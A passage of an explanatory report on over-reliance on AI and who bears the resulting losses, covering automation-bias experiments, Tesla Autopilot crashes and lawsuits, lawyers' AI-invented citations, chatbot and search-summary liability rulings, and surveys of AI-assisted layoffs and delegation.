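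The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people tend to classify better than the AI. Employers can therefore pay for better checking, but they have to know where the AI is weak and reward something that a worker can't fake by clicking a different button.

Psychologists had earlier studied accountability in research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for information oneself. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people held accountable for accuracy were less likely to accept a bad recommendation when other evidence contradicted it.

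The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes misled them. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check more, but conscientiousness may explain both. The reminder may have added little because pilots already know they answer for a flight's safety. Reminding lawyers who already sign every filing that they are accountable could have just as little effect.

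### Whether caution keeps up with the loss

Higher stakes can make people less willing to follow AI, but expected losses hold steady only if caution grows as fast as the stakes. In Shaw and Nave's data, adding money and feedback cut the share of faulty answers that people followed from 80.0% to 57.7%. That 28% drop would offset a rise of about 39% in the loss per error. If the loss per error doubled, the expected loss from a faulty answer would rise by 44% despite the extra care.

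The experiments give little reason to think that people become more careful in proportion to the possible loss. A missed tumour is thousands of times worse than a wrong weather forecast, and a plausible increase in the override rate would make up for that difference only if people caught nearly every error.

Refusing to use AI could make up for weak checking, but people in these experiments refused it in the wrong cases. Students turned down an algorithm that they knew was better than the human because the subject was serious. In the film experiment, nobody told participants that their adviser had a terrible record, and they consulted it on most of the questions even when they were losing money.

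The two groups of experiments also differ in who would bear the loss. Filiz and colleagues raised the loss to other people and recorded whether students used the algorithm. Shaw and Nave, and Marcoccia and colleagues, raised the participants' own loss and recorded whether they accepted bad answers. Johnson's experiment with imaginary patients comes closest to combining the two, but the disease and the size of the bonus changed together. None of these researchers raised only a stranger's loss and measured how carefully people checked the answers. The reluctance to use AI on other people's brain scans may carry over to checking, or it may disappear once the AI is in use and people are short of time.

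## Driver assistance: who is hurt when drivers stop watching

Careless participants in the experiments above lost a little money or harmed an imaginary patient, but a driver who stops watching the road can die or kill anyone in the car's path. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer, accelerate and brake, but the industry classes them as "Level 2", which NHTSA says requires the driver to stay fully and continuously engaged. The driver hands over much of the driving but still has to check it, so looking away is like filing a chatbot's draft without reading it.

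### Benavides v. Tesla

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home from an office in Boca Raton with Autopilot on. He was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were on a date and standing beside the SUV. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

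Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic, but McGee was on a two-lane county road. He was also pressing the accelerator. When a driver ignored its warnings to pay attention, Autopilot switched off until the driver had put the car in park. McGee had triggered 23 of these "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned the car, including one on that drive.

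"I trusted the technology too much," McGee testified (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla. The judge let the plaintiffs argue that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Insurance Journal reports an award against Tesla of $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

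Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026. Two groups supporting Tesla filed briefs on July 9. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) challenges only the punitive damages, arguing that Tesla met industry standards and that someone else was mainly to blame. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also disputes that Tesla should be liable at all, arguing that McGee overrode the car's safety features by steering and accelerating, and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

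If that is right, McGee had delegated less than the word "Autopilot" suggests. He controlled the speed himself and, by the Chamber's account, had one hand on the wheel. But his testimony implies that he was relying on the car to watch for obstacles, which he couldn't do himself while he was under the dashboard.

The verdict also shows how little liability can do to make an individual driver careful. Tesla's compensatory damages were about $43 million for a third of the fault, which implies a total loss of about $129 million and a share of about $86 million for McGee. Hardly any driver could pay even a hundredth of that, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. But McGee also had another reason to watch the road, since hitting a parked SUV at 62 mph could easily have killed him.

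### Drivers who died themselves

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown's Model S hit a truck that was turning across its path near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof. Brown died, and the truck driver was unhurt. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It had shown seven visual warnings and sounded six chimes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation".

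Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Model X steered into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California. He had used Autopilot continuously for almost 19 minutes, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018). The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance on it and his distraction, probably by a phone game, according to Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. The agency also found that Huang would probably have survived if the state had repaired a damaged crash cushion in front of the barrier.

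The third driver, Jeremy Banner, died near Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Truckinginfo's *NTSB findings suggest Tesla's autonomous control activated during fatal crash* describes an accident much like Brown's. With Autopilot on, Banner's Model 3 went under a semitrailer, and the truck driver was unhurt. The NTSB again concluded that the Tesla's driver had relied too much on the automation.

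These cases count against the idea that people are less willing to over-delegate when an error could hurt them. All three drivers had their lives at stake, and none watched the road closely enough. But the cases don't show how often fear of a crash keeps other drivers attentive, because drivers who look up in time seldom appear in accident reports.

Before the crash, Huang had complained about how Autopilot worked, according to Wikipedia's *List of Tesla Autopilot crashes*. His case is some evidence against the idea that people rely on Autopilot because they have never seen it fail. A driver can know that a system makes mistakes and still not expect one in the next minute.

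The same list includes a driver in Kanagawa, Japan, who fell asleep while using Autopilot in April 2018. The car killed a pedestrian. Who gets hurt depends largely on what the car hits, and a driver who stops watching can't know whether that will be a truck, a wall or a person on foot. Brown's death and Benavides's may therefore have come from much the same willingness to rely on the car. Who was hurt is weak evidence of how much the driver cared about strangers.

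### How the deaths and injuries divide

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) doesn't show how much of the physical danger drivers bear themselves, because it doesn't divide deaths or injuries between people inside the Tesla and people outside it. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The most relevant are the 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These caused 14 deaths and 49 injuries, although the injury count covers only the 143 crashes before the end of August 2022. One of the dead or injured cases it describes is a child in North Carolina whom a Tesla seriously injured as they got off a school bus.

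Since 2021, NHTSA has also required carmakers to report serious crashes that happen while driver assistance is on or within 30 seconds of its use. These reports can't settle the question either. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines a field for what the car hit, such as a pedestrian, a motorcycle or a tree, and another for the worst injury to "an involved party", but none for whether that person was the driver, a passenger or someone outside the car. If a car hits a pedestrian and somebody dies, the victim was almost certainly the pedestrian, but if it hits another car, the victim could have been in either.

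The written account of each crash might fill the gap, but Tesla withholds 99.9% of its accounts as confidential, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, which also says that Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports. (FSD is Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also needs constant supervision.) The gap is unlikely to close soon. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes new rules that reduce the number of fields. Companies must still update the worst injury if they learn more, but they don't have to update who suffered it. Tesla reported a record 207 crashes for May 2026, according to Anderson's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*.

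Electrek has matched some of the censored reports to local news stories. By October 15, 2026, it had identified nine fatal crashes, and its descriptions allow a small count:

| Who died | Deaths | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of the Tesla | 4 | Clute, Lake Mary, Mesa, Pattonsburg |
| Passenger in the Tesla | 1 | Batavia |
| Occupant of the Tesla, seat not given | 1 | Vinemont |
| Person in another car | 2 | Buena Vista Township, Vineland |
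| Motorcyclist | 1 | Moraine |

Six of the nine people who died were in the Tesla and three were outside it. These crashes aren't a random sample of fatal crashes, because Electrek could match only those that made the news and had enough detail in the federal data. Even if the sample were random, the share of victims outside the car could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%. It's also unclear how many of the crashes involved inattention. In two, another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped in a traffic lane, and in a third the police suspected a medical emergency.

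Not everyone inside the car is a delegator, either. The passenger who died in Batavia was a third party to the driver's decision, much like a lawyer's client. By this count, only four or five of the nine people who died were supposed to be watching.

An earlier set of federal reports also suggests that a substantial share of those killed were outside the car. Fortune's *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* (2022) reports that four of the crashes that caused the 11 deaths involved motorcycles. A collision is much more likely to kill a motorcyclist than someone in a car, so most of the people killed in those four were probably riders. The data didn't show whether the technology or the driver was at fault.

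The missing information isn't inherently hard to collect. TSLAQ's *Tesla Deaths* (2024), a dataset compiled by critics of Tesla, covers deaths of drivers, other occupants, cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians, and tallies claimed and confirmed uses of Autopilot. It includes only reported deaths, so it shares some of the selection bias of other incident databases.

The federal reporting rules also bias the data. A carmaker must report any crash in which a car using driver assistance hits a pedestrian or cyclist, even if nobody goes to hospital. If only the car's occupants are hurt, it has to report the crash only if someone goes to hospital or dies, or an airbag goes off. This exaggerates the share of minor injuries suffered by people outside the car. But NHTSA found that Tesla receives crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device has fired. Hitting a pedestrian may not set one off,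 so some of those crashes could be missing from the data.

Even a complete count would need a comparison with ordinary driving. If outsiders make up a third of the deaths whether or not Autopilot is on, Autopilot hasn't shifted the danger towards them, though it might still have increased the danger for everyone. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that researchers can't calculate crash rates from the federal data because carmakers don't have to report how far people drive with the system on.

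### Risk compensation

Economists have long suspected that safer cars shift danger onto people outside them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to better protection by taking more risks. Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash. A driver who accepted the old risk of death can now drive fast enough to have twice as many crashes without exceeding that risk. If he does, pedestrians face twice the danger, because the belt doesn't protect them.

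Engineering studies implied that US road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety equipment that regulators required. Peltzman concluded that offsetting effects, including riskier driving, cancelled almost all of this benefit. His data over time suggested that the equipment saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. His comparison across states didn't show the same pattern.

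Later studies disagree about how much drivers compensate. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering (2006) found that airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. So drivers may compensate for some devices, but safety equipment doesn't harm pedestrians as a general rule.

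Driver assistance gives people an obvious way to compensate for the added safety, because it lets them look at their phones. They also notice it working on every bend, whereas a seat belt does little they can feel until they brake hard or crash. A belt protects only its wearer, but a system that brakes for obstacles can also protect pedestrians. If the driver offsets that benefit by watching the road less, both driver and pedestrian may be about as safe as before. The danger shifts towards the pedestrian only if the system protects the driver better than the pedestrian, for instance because it handles highways well and crossings badly.

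Peltzman's drivers also understand what they are trading. They might give up all the safety a device provides, but they wouldn't knowingly become much less safe than they were without it unless they got something worthwhile in return. Brown's car never detected the truck, so at that moment it gave him no extra safety to use up. If drivers who use Autopilot die more often per mile than similar drivers on similar roads without it, misplaced trust would be a better explanation than deliberate compensation. The federal data don't include mileage, so they can't be used to check whether Autopilot users do die more often.

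Speeding is similarly hard to interpret. Brown was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, and McGee was 17 mph over the limit. This could be risk compensation, but some drivers probably take more risks with any car. Brown had eight speeding violations between July 2010 and September 2015 and bought the Tesla only in 2015.

### Misjudged danger or indifference to others

A calculation shows how far indifference to others can explain why drivers look away. Suppose a long glance at a phone has a one in ten million chance of killing the driver and the same chance of killing someone outside the car. If each death costs $10 million, the glance has an expected cost of $1 to the driver and $1 to the other person. Counting both risks, the glance is worthwhile only if the driver values it at more than $2.

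A selfish driver who knows the risk takes any glance worth more than $1. Indifference to others therefore explains glances worth between $1 and $2, but not a glance worth 20 cents, which makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is less than a fifth of what it is. The even split between driver and outsider is an assumption, though Electrek's small count is compatible with it. If outsiders bore nine tenths of the danger, indifference would explain much more.

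NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) supports the idea that drivers misjudge the danger. It describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do. NHTSA reached that conclusion by studying crashes, rival systems and human factors, and the conclusion fits McGee's testimony well. But McGee had a legal interest in blaming the technology, and what someone says after a fatal crash may not match what they believed before it.

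Drivers in the crash data also often seem to have stopped watching altogether. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, more than ten seconds before. Among 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the collision. It is therefore unlikely that most of these drivers saw the danger and decided to let a stranger take the risk, though these figures don't measure how common inattention is.

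Some drivers who stop watching may not have decided to. Watching a car drive itself for half an hour is tedious, and attention can drift even when someone knows the danger. In the economic model, tedium makes checking more burdensome, but a person who daydreams isn't necessarily weighing that burden against the risk. People also reach for dropped phones in cars without driver assistance, so a study would have to compare how often the same drivers look away with the system on and off before blaming delegation.

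Warnings like McGee's strikeouts don't necessarily correct a driver's false belief about the system. He could learn from each one that he had failed to pay attention, but not that the car had failed to detect something. If the car had otherwise driven without incident, he could have taken the 23 strikeouts as evidence that the monitoring was too strict, while each uneventful trip made Autopilot seem more reliable.

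Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording where drivers look on different roads and asking them how likely they think a crash is. A driver who watches carefully near concrete barriers but looks away near cyclists, while expecting the system to fail equally often in both places, is probably giving too little weight to the cyclists' safety. If a driver looks away in both places and thinks the system almost never fails, a larger fine for hitting a cyclist may not help much, since they already look away when their own life is at risk.

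## Lawyers and companies whose AI errors fall on others

When a lawyer files an AI's draft without reading it, most of the harm can fall on the client and the other side. The lawyer, unlike an inattentive driver, is in no physical danger. Judges describe these mistakes in public rulings, so lawyers are among the easiest delegators to study.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings that deal with AI-invented material, usually citations to non-existent cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, and stood at 117 partway through the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though late additions will probably raise the figure. Charlotin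 attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court discussed the AI use and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses some careless filings, including those with fake citations that nobody noticed.

### Lawyers and people who represent themselves

About three in five of the US entries involve people without a lawyer. On October 12, 2026, the legal-data company Vaquill counted 885 self-represented litigants and 587 lawyers among the 1,492 US entries. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives almost the same proportions for 2025, with 308 self-represented litigants and 208 lawyers.

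Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves is a natural test of the third-party claim. If a fake citation loses the case, people who represent themselves bear the loss, while a lawyer's loss falls on the client. If bearing the loss makes people careful, lawyers should get caught more often, relative to their numbers, than people who represent themselves.

Lawyers are probably caught making AI errors less often than people who represent themselves. In 2025, people other than prisoners brought 16.8% of federal civil cases without a lawyer, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. The database also covers state courts, where self-representation is more common. But self-represented people would have to make up about 60% of all parties for lawyers to be equally likely to appear in it.

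The main reason not to make too much of this is that lawyers and self-represented people differ in legal skill. Lawyers can look up a citation in a few minutes, and may notice that a case sounds wrong even before looking it up. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that self-represented people often don't know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to commercial legal databases. In the cost-share model, this means that checking is harder for them and that they perceive a lower error rate. Either could outweigh the effect of having their own case at stake.

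People who represent themselves may also have less to lose than it seems. Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal. A $50,000 claim with a 4% chance of success is worth $2,000 on average, so ruining it with a fake citation costs the plaintiff much less than $50,000. However, many plaintiffs probably overestimate their chances, and someone defending their home from repossession has a lot to lose.

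Self-represented people don't bear the whole loss either, because their opponents and the court also have to check their citations, and courts are often gentler with them than with lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that US courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people since the second half of 2023. The largest award was more than $66,000, but Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that invented citations were often only one of several reasons for a fine. Lawyers can also lose clients or their licence. It is therefore unclear which group bears the larger share of the total loss.

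Comparing lawyers with other lawyers removes some of these problems. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society analysed the lawyers in Charlotin's database up to October 2025. In 56% of cases the plaintiff's lawyers had submitted the invented material, and in 31% the defence had. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so they lose their fee when a case collapses, while defence lawyers usually get paid either way. On that basis we would expect defence lawyers to be more careless. But about nine in ten of the firms were solo or small practices, which have less money for research tools and fewer colleagues to check a draft. If such firms mostly act for plaintiffs, that could explain the difference.

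### Who paid in two recent cases

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla describes a trademark case in which the lawyer Steven Feldman represented Affable, one of the defendants. In June 2025, Feldman filed a brief that cited at least 13 non-existent cases and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found the errors and sent Feldman a list. Feldman asked MacMull to "run" the corrected brief, which MacMull and the judge took as a request to check its citations. MacMull refused and told the court.

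Feldman's written explanation to the judge then included a false quotation. In August he submitted another brief with a non-existent case, even though he had cited the correct case earlier in the lawsuit. He said he had given up a research subscription because of the cost. Judge Failla called the difficulty of finding unreported cases a "red herring", since the case Feldman needed was a published decision and other briefs in the lawsuit had already cited it.

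In February 2026, Judge Failla struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment for its opponent, Flycatcher, because of the conduct of Affable's lawyer, Feldman. Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). Taxpayers covered the court's time. Failla later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

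The lawyers paid more in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good and imposed a $15,500 penalty. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the lead lawyer also had to pay over $80,000 of the defendants' legal fees. A local lawyer, who was supposed to participate meaningfully in the case but hadn't, owed more than $14,000. Vaquill puts the total at $110,204, the largest for any US lawyer in the database.

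The opponents did fairly well in both cases. They had to deal with bad filings, but one won by default and the others got rid of the claims against them. The clients suffered most, and they had chosen their lawyers, so the rulings are better evidence of carelessness with a client's interests than of indifference to strangers. These rulings are also among the harshest on record, and opponents who never notice a fake citation may fare much worse.

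### Whether checking pays for the lawyer

Most penalties are far smaller. Vaquill found a payment of more than $1 in 158 (27%) of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The database records professional discipline in 116 (20%) of the 587.

That has to be weighed against the time a lawyer saves by not checking. Assume that a brief has ten citations and that checking them takes two hours, at $300 an hour, and catches every fake. The error rates come from Liu and colleagues, who gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations it produced. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong, meaning that the case didn't exist or the name didn't match the reference. The best version, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong. The table treats errors as independent and assumes that a lawyer would pay $50,000 to avoid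 professional discipline.

| | 6.57% of citations wrong | 1.23% of citations wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unchecked brief contains a fake | 49% | 12% |
| Average payment per unchecked brief if courts catch every fake | $400 | $90 |
| Chance of getting caught above which the $600 check pays, counting discipline | 11% | 48% |
| Total harm per faulty brief above which everyone together gains from the check | $1,200 | $5,200 |

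Typical payments alone don't justify the check in either column, even if courts catch every fake. The median leaves out a few huge awards, though. If the average payment were $8,000 instead of $3,000, the check would be worthwhile in the first column when courts caught at least 57% of faulty briefs. Fear of discipline matters more, and for a lawyer who highly values a clean record, a fairly small chance of getting caught is enough to justify the check.

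Nobody knows that chance, but opponents do miss some fake cases. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which roughly half the cases cited in a brief either didn't exist or came from a different court from the one named. The judges discovered this themselves and fined the lawyer $5,000. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the lawyers for two defendants failed to raise at least three apparently fictitious cases in the plaintiff's brief. The city's lawyer had concentrated on the part about the city. If the judges hadn't checked either, the people who filed these briefs would have faced no consequences.

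Lawyers who are caught aren't always penalized. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, over a dissent favoring sanctions. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases in 2025 (19%) and 58 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (9%), according to figures in Langham's article, which nonetheless describes a continuing crackdown. Some of the newer cases may still end in fines.

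Courts also punish lawyers for how they respond once someone finds the error. Adam Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the problem suffered serious consequences much less often. That encourages honesty, but it also makes it less risky for a lawyer to skip checking the AI's work and plan to apologise if caught.

So a lawyer can gain by skipping a check even when doing it would be better for everyone combined, as the third-party claim requires. But lawyers may not reason this way. Steven Feldman kept filing false citations after a judge had warned him and was watching his work closely. He was almost certain to be caught, so if he had been weighing penalties against time saved, he would have started checking.

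### Chatbots and search summaries

Companies can show millions of people an AI's unchecked answers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the airline also suggested that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against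 another.

A German court took a similar view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. Schneier reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier writes of what will happen "if the German ruling holds", so Google's liability could still change.

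Both companies had an AI answer their users and wanted the users to check its answers. The subject of a false statement can't check it, even when a user can. Schneier also describes the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries falsely identified MacIsaac as a sex offender. MacIsaac had no way to check what other people would see when they searched.

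Schneier estimates that Google could produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because not every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would be far more than courts could handle.

The rulings move the loss back to the company only when somebody sues. If one in a hundred customers misled like Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal and won C$812, each error would cost the airline about C$8 on average, compared with C$650 for the customer. Bad publicity adds to the airline's cost, and a company may settle other complaints because of a precedent.

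Liability also works better for errors that customers notice. If a chatbot promises a customer too much, the customer can complain and show a screenshot as evidence. If it wrongly tells a customer that they don't qualify for a refund, they may never learn of the mistake. A company that responds only to complaints will fix the first kind of error and leave the second, which saves it money.

### An insurer accused of cutting off care

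Lawsuits over a model called nH Predict allege an error of the second kind. The model estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors and stop paying for care in nursing facilities, and that it knew the model was unreliable. UnitedHealth denies this and says the tool helps to plan care but doesn't decide coverage.

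In February 2025, a judge allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, and dismissed the others. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling isn't a finding that nH Predict denied anyone care or was inaccurate.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed got more than 90% of the denials reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the first figure isn't the model's error rate. Together, the figures imply that the insurer would reverse about 18 of every 10,000 denials. If many of the remaining 9,982 were also wrong, patients would bear nearly all of the loss.

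Even if the plaintiffs proved all this, the case would only partly involve over-delegation. A company that kept using a model because its wrongful denials saved money would be more like the cheats in the die-roll experiments than like a careless delegator.

### Managers who use AI to choose whom to lay off

A company can also delegate decisions about its own workers to AI. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 US managers who already used AI at work, one in four said they used it "often or all the time" to help decide whom to lay off, HR Dive reported. Because of how the sample was chosen, the result doesn't describe managers in general. The survey was also commissioned by ResumeTemplates.com, a website for job seekers, which gets publicity from alarming figures about layoffs.

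Using AI to help with a decision needn't be careless, but it is more worrying that 43% said they at least occasionally let AI make layoff decisions without supervision. Although 91% said they would override a recommendation they disagreed with, a manager who isn't supervising the process may not know enough to disagree. In Freisinger and Schneider's layoff experiments, by contrast, people were less willing to use AI when deciding on others' behalf. Perhaps real managers feel differently when they have many layoffs to decide, or perhaps they interpreted "unsupervised" loosely.

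The employee bears most of the loss from a bad layoff decision, though the employer may be sued. The manager who didn't check the AI's output may lose very little, so a company with strong reasons to be careful can still make careless decisions. Among managers who used AI in layoff decisions, 31% told it to consider frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14% told it to consider age. Julia Toothacre of ResumeTemplates.com warned that discrimination on such grounds is illegal.

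Managers' confidence in the AI also seems to matter. Of those who were confident in its layoff decisions, 80% let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 52% of those who were only somewhat confident. Both groups were deciding about other people's jobs, so who bore the loss can't explain the difference. The survey also didn't cover how managers use AI for decisions that affect only themselves, so it can't test the third-party claim.

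### Agents that affect people who never used them

Customers and employees at least know which company to complain to. But an agent might cancel another passenger's booking or change a colleague's records without that person knowing an AI was involved. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined how well public documents about agents address this problem. They collected 63 documents, including 46 research papers, as well as technical documentation and governance frameworks.

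Shi and DiFranzo found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the documents. Only one document clearly described a way for people to challenge an agent's action and have it reviewed, and it covered AI design in general, not a working agent. Documents could acknowledge effects on customers or co-workers without explaining how those people would be notified or could object.

If companies run agents the way these documents describe, the cost-share model predicts that they will check too little, because people who don't know that an agent harmed them can't complain or sue. But Shi and DiFranzo studied what the documents disclose, and a company may have an appeals process that it left out. They also chose documents with a lot of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and only one person coded them.

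The gap also probably doesn't reflect indifference to strangers in particular. Only two documents clearly explained how to undo or repair an agent's actions, and only six clearly placed a check before a consequential step, though both features would protect the agent's own user. Forty clearly described the tools an agent can use. The writers seem to have focused on what agents can do and neglected what happens when they make mistakes, regardless of who is harmed.

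### Time pressure, ignorance and volume

Liu and colleagues note that lawyers often tell courts they didn't have time to check. Some are surely telling the truth, though a lawyer facing sanctions is unlikely to admit to not caring. Time pressure is also consistent with the third-party claim, since a lawyer with three hours of work and two hours to do it has to skip something, and may skip the work where a mistake would hurt someone else.

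Lack of time is sometimes a poor excuse for not checking. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in a brief were false. The lawyer then knew which cases to read, but corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks, which left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

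The same lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. According to Charlotin, the court in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case, identified five other cases in which the same firm or lawyer had confessed to misusing AI despite training. Lawyers like these know that AI invents things, but they may still expect a given draft to be fine, especially if it comes from a product sold to lawyers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal court that, in October 2026, reviewed filings whose author had admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for people without legal training.

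How much lawyers use AI explains the trend better than who bears the loss. By Vaquill's count, the number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Throughout that period, clients bore the loss of their cases and lawyers risked sanctions, so neither can account for a ninetyfold increase. Many more lawyers using AI can, although part of the increase comes from better recording, since Charlotin began compiling the database only in April 2025. The decline during 2026 also happened without any obvious change in who pays. Better AI is the most likely reason, although Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in free ChatGPT models up to late 2025. Errors may also have become harder to spot, since a real case that doesn't support the argument is less noticeable than an invented one.

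Who bears the loss could still affect how many careless filings there are at any one time, but measuring that would require knowing how many filings people draft with AI. The best estimate is for people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compared the style of federal complaints from before and after generative AI and attributed 13.9% of the later ones to AI drafting. It excluded standard forms and covered only civil rights and certain other statutory cases. The Decoder reports that people without lawyers brought 41,490 federal lawsuits in fiscal year 2025. If AI drafted 13.9% of all those complaints, that would be about 5,800. Charlotin's database has 308 self-represented litigants for 2025 from all US courts, or about one for every 19 of those AI-drafted complaints. Nobody has published a comparable figure for lawyers, so we can't tell whether lawyers check AI drafts more carefully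 than self-represented litigants or file fewer of them.

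## When the delegator's own money, data or health is at stake

A lawyer who files an AI's draft unread mostly puts a client's case at risk. Someone who gives an agent access to their own mailbox, or follows a chatbot's advice about a rash, has more of their own to lose. If personal risk makes people less willing to delegate, we would expect these people to keep the AI away from the task or watch it closely.

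### What people say they would hand over

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Sarah Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so they were probably more open to delegating than the average American. Each person saw nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if it could do the whole task.

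| Area of life | Average amount people wanted AI to do (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
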